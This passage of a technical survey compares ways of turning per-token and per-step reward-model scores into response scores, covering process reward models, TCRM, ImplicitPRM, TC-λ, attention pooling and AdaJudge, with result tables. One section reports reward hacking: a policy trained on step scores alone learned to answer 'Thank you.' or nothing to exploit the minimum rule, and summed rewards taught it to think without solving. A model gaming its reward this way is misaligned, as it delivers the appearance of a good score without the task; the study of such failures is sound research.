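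If the scores were perfect, the choice of rule might not matter. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines correctness so that a solution reaches the right answer exactly when all its steps are correct, and counts every step after an error as incorrect. A perfect model would then give 1 to every correct step and 0 to every step from the first error onward. The product, the minimum and the last step's score would all be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The rules give different results in practice because real scores contain errors and because some solutions reach the right answer through a wrong step.

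Training labels strongly affect how often a model finds the faulty step in a solution that still reaches the correct answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on two public datasets. On such solutions, the version trained on PRM800K's human labels found the faulty step in 38.2% of cases on average, while the version trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels found it in 3.8%.

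Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score for reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum of the step scores for those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. Their detailed results support only part of this recommendation. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks when each reward model picks one of eight solutions written by a Qwen model with 7 or 72 billion parameters.

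| Reward model | Step labels | 7B: last | 7B: product | 7B: minimum | 72B: last | 72B: product | 72B: minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** | 68.0 | **68.1** | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 | 66.6 | **69.4** | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 | 67.5 | **69.3** | 67.8 |
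| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | **69.5** | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** | 68.6 | **69.4** | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, checked by a judge | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 | 69.5 | **69.9** | 69.7 |

Using the last step's score does give the worst results for the two models whose labels involve people or a judge. But among the four models with plain Monte Carlo labels, it wins only one of eight comparisons. Much of its deficit comes from one benchmark, MMLU STEM, where the RLHFlow-Mistral model picked a right answer from the larger solver 67.1% of the time with the last step and 83.4% with the product. Without that benchmark, the last step leads for three of the four models on the 7-billion-parameter solver, by at most about one percentage point. The argument from what the labels mean is sound, but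 its effect in these data is small enough for one unusual benchmark to reverse it.

One reason may be that Monte Carlo labels come in two forms. Soft labels record the share of completions that succeed, while hard labels, as Zhang and colleagues define them, mark a step as correct if any of eight completions succeeds. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that each completion has a 20% chance of success, the soft label averages 0.2, but the hard label has a 0.83 probability (1 − 0.8⁸) of being 1. Hard labels therefore come closer to marking whether the step is correct, so multiplying step scores should work better with a model trained on them than with one trained on soft labels, such as Snell and colleagues' model.

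Taking the lowest step score and taking the last step score also often give the same result. For several of the models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in over 40% of solutions. The test somewhat favours using the last step, because it checks only the final answer. Rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning therefore counts as a mistake.

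### Comparisons from 2026

Newer experiments mostly find small differences between the rules. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step's score with the product of the step scores for choosing one of eight solutions, using solutions from four language models. Averaged over three benchmarks, the two rules were within 0.2 points for three of the models, and the last step did 1.0 point better for the fourth. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tried five rules on problems that combine images and text, and the geometric mean was always best or close to it. Two cruder rules, the share of correct steps and the position of the first error, gave broadly similar results.

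*PRISM* (2026) uses both meanings. A language model marks each step as correct, neutral or incorrect and gives a separate verdict on the final answer. If the verdict is "incorrect", the solution scores below 0.3, regardless of how the model marked its steps. If it is "correct", the score starts at 0.5 and rises with the quality of the steps. Step quality therefore helps rank solutions whose answers the model judges correct, but can't raise a solution with an answer judged incorrect above them.

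### Summed step rewards in reinforcement learning

The choice of rule has had larger effects in reinforcement learning, where the policy can adapt to it. The standard method credits each step with its return, the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this sum is the main reason training on step scores so often goes wrong.

They illustrate it with a nine-step response from their own training. The first three steps contain thinking about the problem, and the other six contain a solution with mistakes. The third column below uses the standard method, and the last two use their replacement at two settings of a temperature T.

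| Step | Reward | Return, sum | Return, T = 1 | Return, T = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
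| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Training makes a step more likely if its return is positive and less likely if it is negative. Summing the scores makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including the two that scored well, so the policy learns to think about problems without solving them.

Cheng and colleagues want the return to equal the lowest reward in the response, up to the step where it occurs, and zero afterwards. They get close to this by reweighting the rewards and leaving the rest of the algorithm alone:

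r*ₖ = rₖ · exp(−rₖ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)].

Low rewards get most of the weight, and as T approaches zero only the lowest counts. The weights add up to one, so the total doesn't drift with length as the soft minimum over tokens does. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the return at the first step is −0.66, close to the true minimum of −0.70. Training then makes every step up to the worst one less likely, as a penalty for a wrong answer would.

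They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using step scores from a reward model fitted to PRM800K. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average over five benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. Training with the minimum stayed stable for over 200 updates and reached a reported average of 49.3, although the five reported scores average 48.3. Rewarding only correct final answers also gave 48.3, but needed about three times as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

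The size of the rewards may explain part of the collapse. A sum over nine steps can be nine times as large as any single reward, which makes the updates larger too. Averaging the rewards would remove that difference. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares the mean with the minimum in training on medical exam questions. When the model was trained on the mean, the reward climbed to nearly 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. Accuracy improved with the minimum and stayed above the starting point. The policy could raise the mean by surrounding a bad step with good ones. For example, adding six steps at 0.95 to solution A would raise its mean from 0.75 to 0.87 but leave its minimum at 0.3.

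The policy can also exploit the minimum, since a response with almost no steps has almost nothing that can score badly. Around update 270, the policy that Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone began to answer with "Thank you." or with nothing at all. The causal mask prevents the reward model from seeing whether anything follows such a line, so it can't lower the score because the line is the entire answer. The same failure appeared in every run that relied on step scores alone. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented it and raised the benchmark average to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, a small competition set, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Training with the sum still collapsed at update 25 when final-answer rewards were added.

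## Training the earlier positions to predict the final score

Under the final-position rule, earlier positions have no training target. In Nikulkov's conventionally trained models, the scores halfway through a response ranked pairs little better than chance. Better early scores would let a developer drop weak samples before they are finished, or find where an answer goes wrong.

The first half of a response already contains much of the information needed to predict its final score. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the opening part of every response in several preference datasets. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on these shortened responses and tested it on RewardBench. The table gives its accuracy in percent for each share of the response kept.

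| Training data | All | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Keeping half of each response lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. People wrote the SHP responses, so the effect isn't limited to text from language models. But accuracy varied much more within individual categories than overall. With the Skywork responses cut to 40% of their length, accuracy on chat prompts fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. At 33%, accuracy on reasoning fell back to 70.6%. These swings suggest a noisy measurement, so the slightly higher overall accuracy at 40% is poor evidence that the rest of a response lowers accuracy.

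Nikulkov used the same Skywork dataset, so the halfway scores were probably poor because the earlier positions weren't trained to predict the final score, rather than because half a response contains too little information. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses whatever scores it gives unfinished ones. Their example is a model that outputs zero at every token except the last.

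### What an unfinished response should score

Nikulkov's remedy is called temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM). It gives each position a target, the average final score of responses that begin with the text so far:

sₜ = E[R | x, y₁, …, yₜ],

where x is the prompt, y₁, …, yₜ are the response's tokens up to position t, and R is the score at the final position. Suppose 70% of the responses with a certain opening end with a score of 2 and the other 30% end with −1. The target at the end of that opening is 0.7 · 2 − 0.3 · 1 = 1.1.

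A preference dataset usually contains only one continuation of any given opening, so nobody can compute this average directly. Squared error gets around the problem. If the network outputs v for the opening above, its expected squared error is

0.7 · (v − 2)² + 0.3 · (v + 1)²,

which is lowest at v = 1.1. Training each early score to match whatever final score its response received therefore pushes it towards the average, as long as the network treats similar openings alike. The causal mask already limits each score to the text that the average takes as given.

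The average also depends on who writes the rest. If a stronger writer turned the same opening into a response that scores 2 in 90% of cases, the target would be 1.7. If a weaker writer did so in 40% of cases, it would be 0.2. During training, the writers are the people or models that produced the dataset. The score at an earlier position therefore predicts the final score rather than grading the text so far, so an opening that contains a mistake can score well if writers usually correct such mistakes.

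Nikulkov tested how well the forecasts carry over to other data by training and testing on different datasets. On UltraFeedback pairs, a TCRM model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 76.1% correctly at the halfway point and 81.9% at the end. One trained on Skywork data ranked 71.1% and 75.4% correctly. Accuracy fell less at the halfway point (5.0 points) than at the end (6.5 points), although the test changed the prompts and labels as well as the writers.

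### The two added loss terms

TCRM keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on the final scores and adds two terms for each response. With m positions, they are

L_lookahead = Σₜ (sₜ − sg[sₘ])²

L_smooth = Σₜ (sₜ − sg[sₜ₊₁])²,

where both sums run over t = 1, …, m − 1. The lookahead term pulls every score towards the final one, and the smoothness term pulls every score towards the next. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a fixed number when computing gradients. The total loss is

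L = L_BT + 0.1 · L_smooth + 0.01 · L_lookahead,

with the added terms computed for both the chosen and the rejected response.

For example, a response might have the scores 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4. The first three differ from the final score by −0.2, 0.1 and −0.5. Squaring and adding these differences gives a lookahead term of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.30. The differences between neighbouring scores are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.5, so the smoothness term is 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.70. After weighting, the two terms add 0.073 to the loss.

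The stop-gradient lets later scores influence earlier ones, but not the reverse. Without it, the lookahead term would also pull the final score of 0.4 down towards the lower scores before it, even if the labeller had preferred this response. The smoothness term would pull each score to halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. If the previous score is 0 and the next averages 1, the score would settle at 0.5, although the right forecast is 1.

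With the stop-gradient, the smoothness term leads to the same target as the lookahead term, but indirectly. The second-last score is trained toward the average of the last, the third-last toward the average of the second-last, and so on back to the start. An average of averages is the overall average, so every position ends up predicting the final score. A token that changes the expected final score should still make the per-token score jump.

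Both terms are standard ways to train a value function, which in reinforcement learning predicts the total reward still to come. Here the only reward comes at the end, so without discounting the total is R from every position. The lookahead term trains each prediction towards the total that followed, as Monte Carlo methods do, and the smoothness term trains it towards the next prediction, as temporal-difference methods do. Unlike ordinary value learning, this training uses the reward model's own final score in place of an observed reward.

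A Monte Carlo target is noisy at early positions because it depends on everything still to be written. The next prediction is a steadier target, but it is wrong until training has corrected it. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the steadier target can help in a simple case. A sequence passes through layers of W possible states, moves at random from each layer to the next, and ends in one of two outcomes. For a state in the first layer, learning from the next prediction gives a squared error W times smaller than learning from outcomes, given enough data. The error is smaller because sequences that start in different states can later pass through the same one, so outcomes from one starting state improve the estimates for others. Two texts with different openings never become the same text, and Maystre and colleagues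 acknowledge that their proof doesn't apply to language models.

As written, TCRM's added terms are sums over positions, so a 1,000-token response contributes about ten times as many summands as a 100-token one. Anyone reimplementing TCRM with averages instead would need much larger weights. An appendix refers to a third added term, but Nikulkov defines and lists weights for only these two.

### Splitting the final score into increments

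The increment at a position is its score minus the score before it. If an empty response counts as 0, the scores 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4 have these increments:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Increment | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The increments sum to the final score because every earlier score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

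s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) + … + (sₘ − sₘ₋₁) = sₘ.

Adding up the increments therefore gives the same result as the final-position rule and adds no length bias. Adding up the scores themselves gives 1.0 here and would bring back all the problems of a sum. A developer who weights sentence increments unequally, or gives each one to the policy as a separate reward, can compare the resulting total with the final-position score.

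This is arithmetic and holds for any row of numbers, including untrained ones. In the Reddit summary, "alone" has an increment of 2.10 and the question mark after it has one of 2.07, but those figures don't measure what either token added to the summary. Under TCRM, an increment measures how far the forecast moved when the token appeared. After the opening with a forecast of 1.1, a token that makes the good outcome certain raises the forecast by 0.9, and one that makes the bad outcome certain lowers it by 2.1. Weighted by their chances of 70% and 30%, these changes average zero. A correct token that was expected therefore raises the forecast only a little, while an unexpected mistake lowers it a lot.

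Nikulkov gives an example of a model listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writing 10 in place of 8. The TCRM score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow, while the conventional model's scores fluctuate throughout. When the question is about the capital of Italy and the answer is "It is Rome", the score falls over the first two words and rises at "Rome". "It is" lowers the predicted final score because this reward model scores direct answers higher, even though the words don't make the answer worse.

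The first increment includes the prompt's whole arbitrary offset, because the empty response counts as 0. An auditor who compares increments across prompts should therefore leave the first one out.

### Other ways to train the earlier positions

DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's RLHF code, applies the preference label at many positions directly. According to the code quoted in *DeepSpeed-Chat RLHF 阶段代码解读(1)*, a Chinese-language walkthrough, the program finds the first token at which the two responses differ. From there on it pairs their scores position by position and averages the Bradley–Terry loss over the n pairs:

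L = (1/n) · Σₜ −log σ(sₜ^chosen − sₜ^rejected).

It also records the score at the end of each response for reference. Starting at the first difference makes sense because the scores before it are identical and would add a constant log 2 with no gradient.

The loss pairs the two responses' tokens by index alone. In the earlier worked example, "The sky is blue." against "The sky is green most days.", it compares "blue" with "green", then the full stop with "most", then the chosen response's end token with "days". Over those three pairs the loss is 0.19. The quoted code cuts both rows at the same end index, so when lengths differ it must either drop the tail of the longer response or compare it with padding. Including the two remaining positions, where the chosen row holds only padding, raises the loss to 0.55. Developers who use this code should check which end index it takes.

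Rashid and colleagues use nearly the same loss. They assume that the opening of a preferred response is better than an equally long opening of the rejected one, and train on a random sample of such pairs. On summaries, sampling 1.5 times as many pairs as the original dataset contains worked about as well as sampling three times as many.

They also prove that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ(s_A − s_B) is the probability that a response beginning with opening A is preferred to one beginning with opening B. This differs from TCRM's target. Suppose A leads to a final score of 4 in 30% of cases and −1 in the rest, while B always leads to 0. A has the higher average final score, 0.5 compared with 0. But a response that starts with A has only a 48% chance of being preferred, so under this loss B scores slightly higher.

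To test the scores, Rashid and colleagues used them to steer a language model as it wrote, adding a multiple of the score to the log-probability of each of the ten most likely next tokens. On Reddit summaries, the results averaged 2.36 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, an earlier method that steers with a reward model trained only on complete responses. Part of that gap arises because the new method samples tokens, while ARGS always takes the top one. When the new method also took the top token, its average was 2.06. On dialogue, the two methods tied at −0.97 when both took the top token.

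Maystre and colleagues' method, TC-λ, mixes later predictions with the final label. It was designed for classifiers, whose output pₜ is a probability. The target at position t of a text with T tokens is

zₜ = λ^(T−t) · label + (1 − λ) · (pₜ₊₁ + λ · pₜ₊₂ + … + λ^(T−t−1) · p_T).

If λ is 0.5, two tokens remain, the label is 1 and the next two predictions are 0.6 and 0.8, the target is 0.25 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.75. Setting λ to 1 copies the label to every position, as Cobbe and colleagues did for mathematics solutions, while setting it to 0 uses only the next prediction. On four text classification datasets, classifiers trained with TC-λ were 1.2 to 5.7 points more accurate after four tokens than those trained by copying the label. On the full text, they were also 0.2 to 1.2 points more accurate than classifiers trained only at the last token, so training the earlier positions may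 slightly improve the final prediction.

In a test on grade-school mathematics with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, TC-λ distinguished correct from incorrect solutions nearly 70% of the time after eight tokens. Maystre and colleagues then generated the first ten tokens of each of 2N solutions, completed only the N most promising, and picked the best of those. This matched the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n with 23% to 33% fewer tokens.

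ImplicitPRM, from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, has no scoring head. It uses the DPO reward, a sum of β · log[π(yᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ)] over the tokens, and takes the running total up to position t as the score there. That total satisfies

Qₜ = β · log E[exp(R/β)],

where the average runs over ways in which the starting model π₀ could finish the response. The proof is short. In exp(R/β), the ratios for the remaining tokens multiply the probability that π₀ writes them, so π₀ cancels and leaves the probability under π. Summed over all possible endings, those probabilities come to 1, and only the ratios for the tokens already written are left.

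Qₜ is an exponential average of the final reward, which gives more weight to the best endings, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation. If half the endings score 1 and half score 0, the plain average is 0.5. At β = 0.05, the value they train with, Qₜ is 0.97, which is closer to the best score than to the average. The formula also holds for any pair of language models, trained or not, so only experiments can show whether the running total tracks quality.

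### Accuracy at the halfway point and at the end

Nikulkov trained all three kinds of model on the same Skywork pairs, using a version of TC-λ adapted to preference data. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs ranked correctly.

| Base model | Halfway: final position only | Halfway: ImplicitPRM | Halfway: TC-λ | Halfway: TCRM | End: final position only | End: ImplicitPRM | End: TC-λ | End: TCRM |
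| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 75.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 83.3 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 77.8 | 62.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 83.0 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 79.7 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 93.6 |
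| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 78.3 | – | 88.9 | 93.5 | 82.6 | – | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 84.4 | 92.3 | 92.5 |

TCRM improved the halfway scores of every model and changed final accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, a gain of 28.8 points, although Nikulkov's abstract describes a rise from 50% to as much as 88.9%. The largest gain was 33.6 points, for Llama, and the smallest was 5.3, for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. ImplicitPRM ranks half-responses better than TCRM in three of the smaller models, but its final accuracy is 5.7 to 11 points below the conventional model's, so it is a poor replacement wherever the final score matters most.

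Nikulkov considers the small gap between TCRM's early and final scores the strongest evidence that the early scores are good forecasts. But the lookahead term penalises that gap, and a model could shrink it just by narrowing the range of all its scores. Accuracy at the halfway point is more convincing because the range doesn't affect it.

Results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of that benchmark, are mixed. With Llama and the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, TCRM scored 0.8 to 5.8 points higher than the conventional model. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 71.1, below the conventional model (72.2) and TC-λ (72.6). That result conflicts with Nikulkov's statement that TCRM consistently outperforms all baselines at larger scales.

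The ablations, all on Llama 3.1 8B, show why the weights are small:

| Added terms | Halfway | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.4 | 92.6 |
| Smoothness, weight 0.1 | 61.1 | 92.4 |
| Smoothness, weight 3 | 82.1 | 91.5 |
| Smoothness, weight 10 | 76.7 | 87.3 |
| Lookahead, weight 0.01 | 77.9 | 92.7 |
| Lookahead, weight 0.03 | 80.3 | 92.0 |
| Lookahead, weight 0.1 | 66.8 | 88.3 |
| Smoothness 0.1 and lookahead 0.01 | 84.7 | 92.5 |

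Using both terms at low weights gives higher accuracy at the halfway point than using either alone at any weight Nikulkov tried, and it barely lowers accuracy at the end. Weighting either term too heavily lowers accuracy at both points. The conventional Llama model's halfway accuracy is 51.1% in one table and 53.4% in the other, so differences of a couple of points may be noise.

Nikulkov reports that final accuracy falls faster when the lookahead term has no stop-gradient, but the published figures show the opposite at six of the seven weights. At a weight of 0.1, for example, final accuracy is 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it. The two tables may have swapped labels. Until someone clears this up, only the theory supports using the stop-gradient.

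### How close the scores come to true forecasts

Nikulkov tested three properties of a correct forecast that can be checked from the scores. One is that the forecast should be neither too high nor too low on average. In the Skywork data, TCRM's early scores were too low for chosen responses and too high for rejected ones, and both errors shrank as the text went on. Perfect forecasts would show the same pattern, because the label depends partly on text the model hasn't seen yet, and responses that end up chosen tend to score higher than their early forecasts. Detecting a real bias would therefore require averaging the errors over both groups.

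As expected, the error also shrank as more of the response became visible. It didn't reach zero just before the end, because the score often jumped sharply at the end token. Until that token appears, the response could still add something right or wrong. Even a TCRM model's final score should therefore be read at the end token rather than one token earlier.

TCRM fails only the last test. If a forecast uses all the available information, its remaining error should be unrelated to the forecast. Nikulkov found a positive correlation between the two. Responses with high early scores tended to finish even higher, and those with low early scores even lower, so the early scores are too moderate. This may not matter for ranking unfinished responses, but a threshold such as "stop if the expected score is below −1" would need recalibrating on held-out data.

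### Finding the faulty step

If the scores at earlier positions track how a solution is going, they should fall at a wrong step. ProcessBench tests this by having a model find the first error in a mathematics solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on faulty and on correct solutions, so a model that finds 40% of the errors and recognises 80% of the correct solutions as error-free gets 53. Nikulkov marked a step as wrong when the score fell by more than a threshold over that step, or made a similar comparison after applying a sigmoid to the scores.

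| Model | Labels | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Steps | 56.5 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics data | Final answers | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 43.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral, Llama 3.1 8B | Steps | 28.4 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, Skywork data | Preferences | 23.7 |

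Good step labels still help a great deal. The top model is nine times the size of the TCRM model, but its 7-billion-parameter version leads TCRM by nearly as much. TCRM, which uses no step labels, outscores models trained on weaker ones. Most of its result comes from the training data, since the same method trained on general preferences scores 21 points lower. A developer can't expect the two loss terms alone to turn a general-purpose chat reward model into a good checker of mathematical steps.

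TCRM's lead over ImplicitPRM is also fragile. Nikulkov chose each model's threshold on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, which also counts towards the average. On the other three parts, TCRM averages 36.9 and ImplicitPRM 33.6, but a version of ImplicitPRM that drops the starting model from the formula averages 37.8.

### One model for reward and value in PPO

PPO normally trains a separate value model to forecast the reward of each unfinished response. Developers often start it from the reward model, whose scores at earlier positions are poor forecasts. In Nikulkov's runs, a value model started this way took 20 to 30 updates to become accurate. A TCRM model makes usable forecasts from the first update. With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, Nikulkov tried using a frozen TCRM model as both the reward model and the value model, and also tried training a small adapter on top of it for the value role.

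| | Ordinary PPO | TCRM with adapter | TCRM frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak memory per GPU (GB) | 75.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Time per training step (seconds) | 66.4 | 67.7 | 54.1 |

The abstract's claim of saving 27% in memory and 19% in time "with matching LLM quality" combines results from two set-ups. Only the frozen version saved time, but the direct comparison of answers used the adapter version, which was slightly slower than ordinary PPO. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the TCRM-trained policy on 33.7% of 1,000 prompts and the ordinary one on 34.3%. On the rest, the two tied or the preference depended on the order of the answers. A test of this size could miss a difference of about five points either way. For the frozen version, the evidence of equal quality is that a separate reward model gave its responses similar scores.

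Whether freezing works also depends on how the code applies the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nikulkov put the penalty in the policy's loss. If the code instead subtracts it from the reward, as in Stiennon and colleagues' objective, the value model also has to predict future penalties, and a frozen reward model was not trained on any. The predictions also assume that the rest of a response will resemble the training data, which becomes less likely as the policy changes. The frozen run ended with 26% less drift than ordinary PPO, so it was a fairly weak test of that assumption.

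## Learning how much each position should count

Temporally coherent training makes the earlier scores informative, but the response score still comes only from the final position. A mean uses every position but weights them equally, regardless of content. With attention pooling, the network learns how much weight to give each position, so an arithmetic error in a long answer can count more than the pleasantries around it.

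### From hidden states to weights

The method adds one learned vector, a, to an ordinary reward model. For a response with m positions, the code then takes four steps:

1. Compute a relevance score uₜ = a·hₜ from the hidden state at each position.
2. Turn the relevance scores into weights with a softmax, βₜ = exp(uₜ) / [exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₘ)]. The weights are positive and add up to one.
3. Add up the weighted hidden states to get one vector, z = β₁h₁ + … + βₘhₘ.
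4. Apply the head to z to get the response score.

In an invented example with three positions, each hidden state has two numbers. The vector a is (0, 1), so it picks out only the second number. The head has w = (1, 0) and b = 0.5, so its output depends only on the first.

| Position | Hidden state | Relevance u | exp(u) | Weight β | Position score s | β · s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
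| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 1.5 | 0.135 |
| 2 | (−2, 2) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −1.5 | −0.998 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.5 | 0.367 |

The pooled vector is (−0.996, 1.575), and the head turns it into −0.996 + 0.5 = −0.496. Adding up the last column gives the same number, as it does for any weighted average with a linear head. A plain mean would give 0.5, and the final-position rule 1.5.

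Several of the fixed rules are special cases or limits of this one. If a is zero, all the weights are equal and the result is the mean, so initializing a to zero starts training from the mean. If a points the opposite way from w, low-scoring positions get the most weight, and the result approaches the minimum as a gets longer. If the end token's relevance score is far above all the others, the result is close to that of the final-position rule.

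Repeating every hidden state leaves the score unchanged, because the weights always add up to one. But a single important position loses influence as the response grows. If its relevance score is 5 higher than every other position's, its weight is 0.60 in a response of 100 tokens and 0.13 in one of 1,000. To keep its weight the same, that gap would have to grow with the logarithm of the length. A model trained on short answers may therefore give a flaw less weight in a long one, though still more than a mean would.

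Training adjusts the weights as well as the scores. With a linear head, the response score R changes with each relevance score at the rate

∂R/∂uₜ = βₜ · (sₜ − R).

In the example, the three rates are 0.18, −0.67 and 0.49. If the labeller preferred this response, training pushes R up and so moves weight away from the bad second position, and it does the opposite if the labeller rejected the response. The same vector a sets the weights for both responses in a pair, so training can't simply reduce the weight on flaws in good answers and increase it on flaws in bad ones.

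The code must set the relevance scores of padding positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Setting them to zero would give each padding position the same weight as position 1 in the table. A developer also has to save and reload *a* with the model. Standard sequence-classification code applies the head at the final position, so it would return 1.5 for this response instead of −0.496.

### Three kinds of pooling and a router

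*AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) combines three kinds of pooling in one reward model. One branch takes the hidden state at the last response token, another averages over the response, and the third uses attention pooling over the prompt and response together. Each branch has its own small multi-layer head that produces a score. Another small network, the router, produces three weights that add up to one, and the response score is the weighted average of the branch scores.

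The router receives an average of the prompt's hidden states, on the idea that the best way to pool depends on the task. For instance, a wrong final answer to a mathematics problem shows up at the end, while an unsafe passage may be anywhere. The router also receives the three pooled vectors, which depend on the response, so it can weight the two responses in a pair differently. With only the prompt as input, it would give both the same weights. If both responses get branch scores of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.6, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give a response score of 0.02, while weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.50, so the router's weights alone can determine which response wins.

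For comparison, Miao and colleagues trained reward models that use only the last token or only a mean, with the same three base models, 40,500 preference pairs and loss. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model | RM-Bench: last token | RM-Bench: mean | RM-Bench: AdaJudge | JudgeBench: last token | JudgeBench: mean | JudgeBench: AdaJudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.0 | 54.7 | 59.8 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 59.4 |
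| Qwen3-4B | 67.6 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 66.0 |

On RM-Bench, the last token scores higher than the mean with one base model, lower with another, and the same with the third. On JudgeBench, the mean scores slightly higher with all three, but the figures appear to come from a test set of 350 pairs, so its leads would be only 2, 6 and 1 pairs. AdaJudge's leads over the better of these two fixed rules would be 13, 7 and 9 pairs. Miao and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary across repeated training runs, so it's unclear how many of these differences would remain in a second run.

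The totals on RM-Bench are similar, but the differences within the benchmark are larger. Each prompt has one good and one bad response in each of three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. In "easy" comparisons the better response has the more elaborate style, in "hard" ones the worse response does, and in "normal" ones the styles match. The next table shows how many points the mean gains or loses relative to the last token.

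| Base model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +0.1 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −6.4 | +0.3 | −4.9 | −5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +5.0 | −2.1 | +1.0 | +6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −2.4 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −1.7 | +8.8 |

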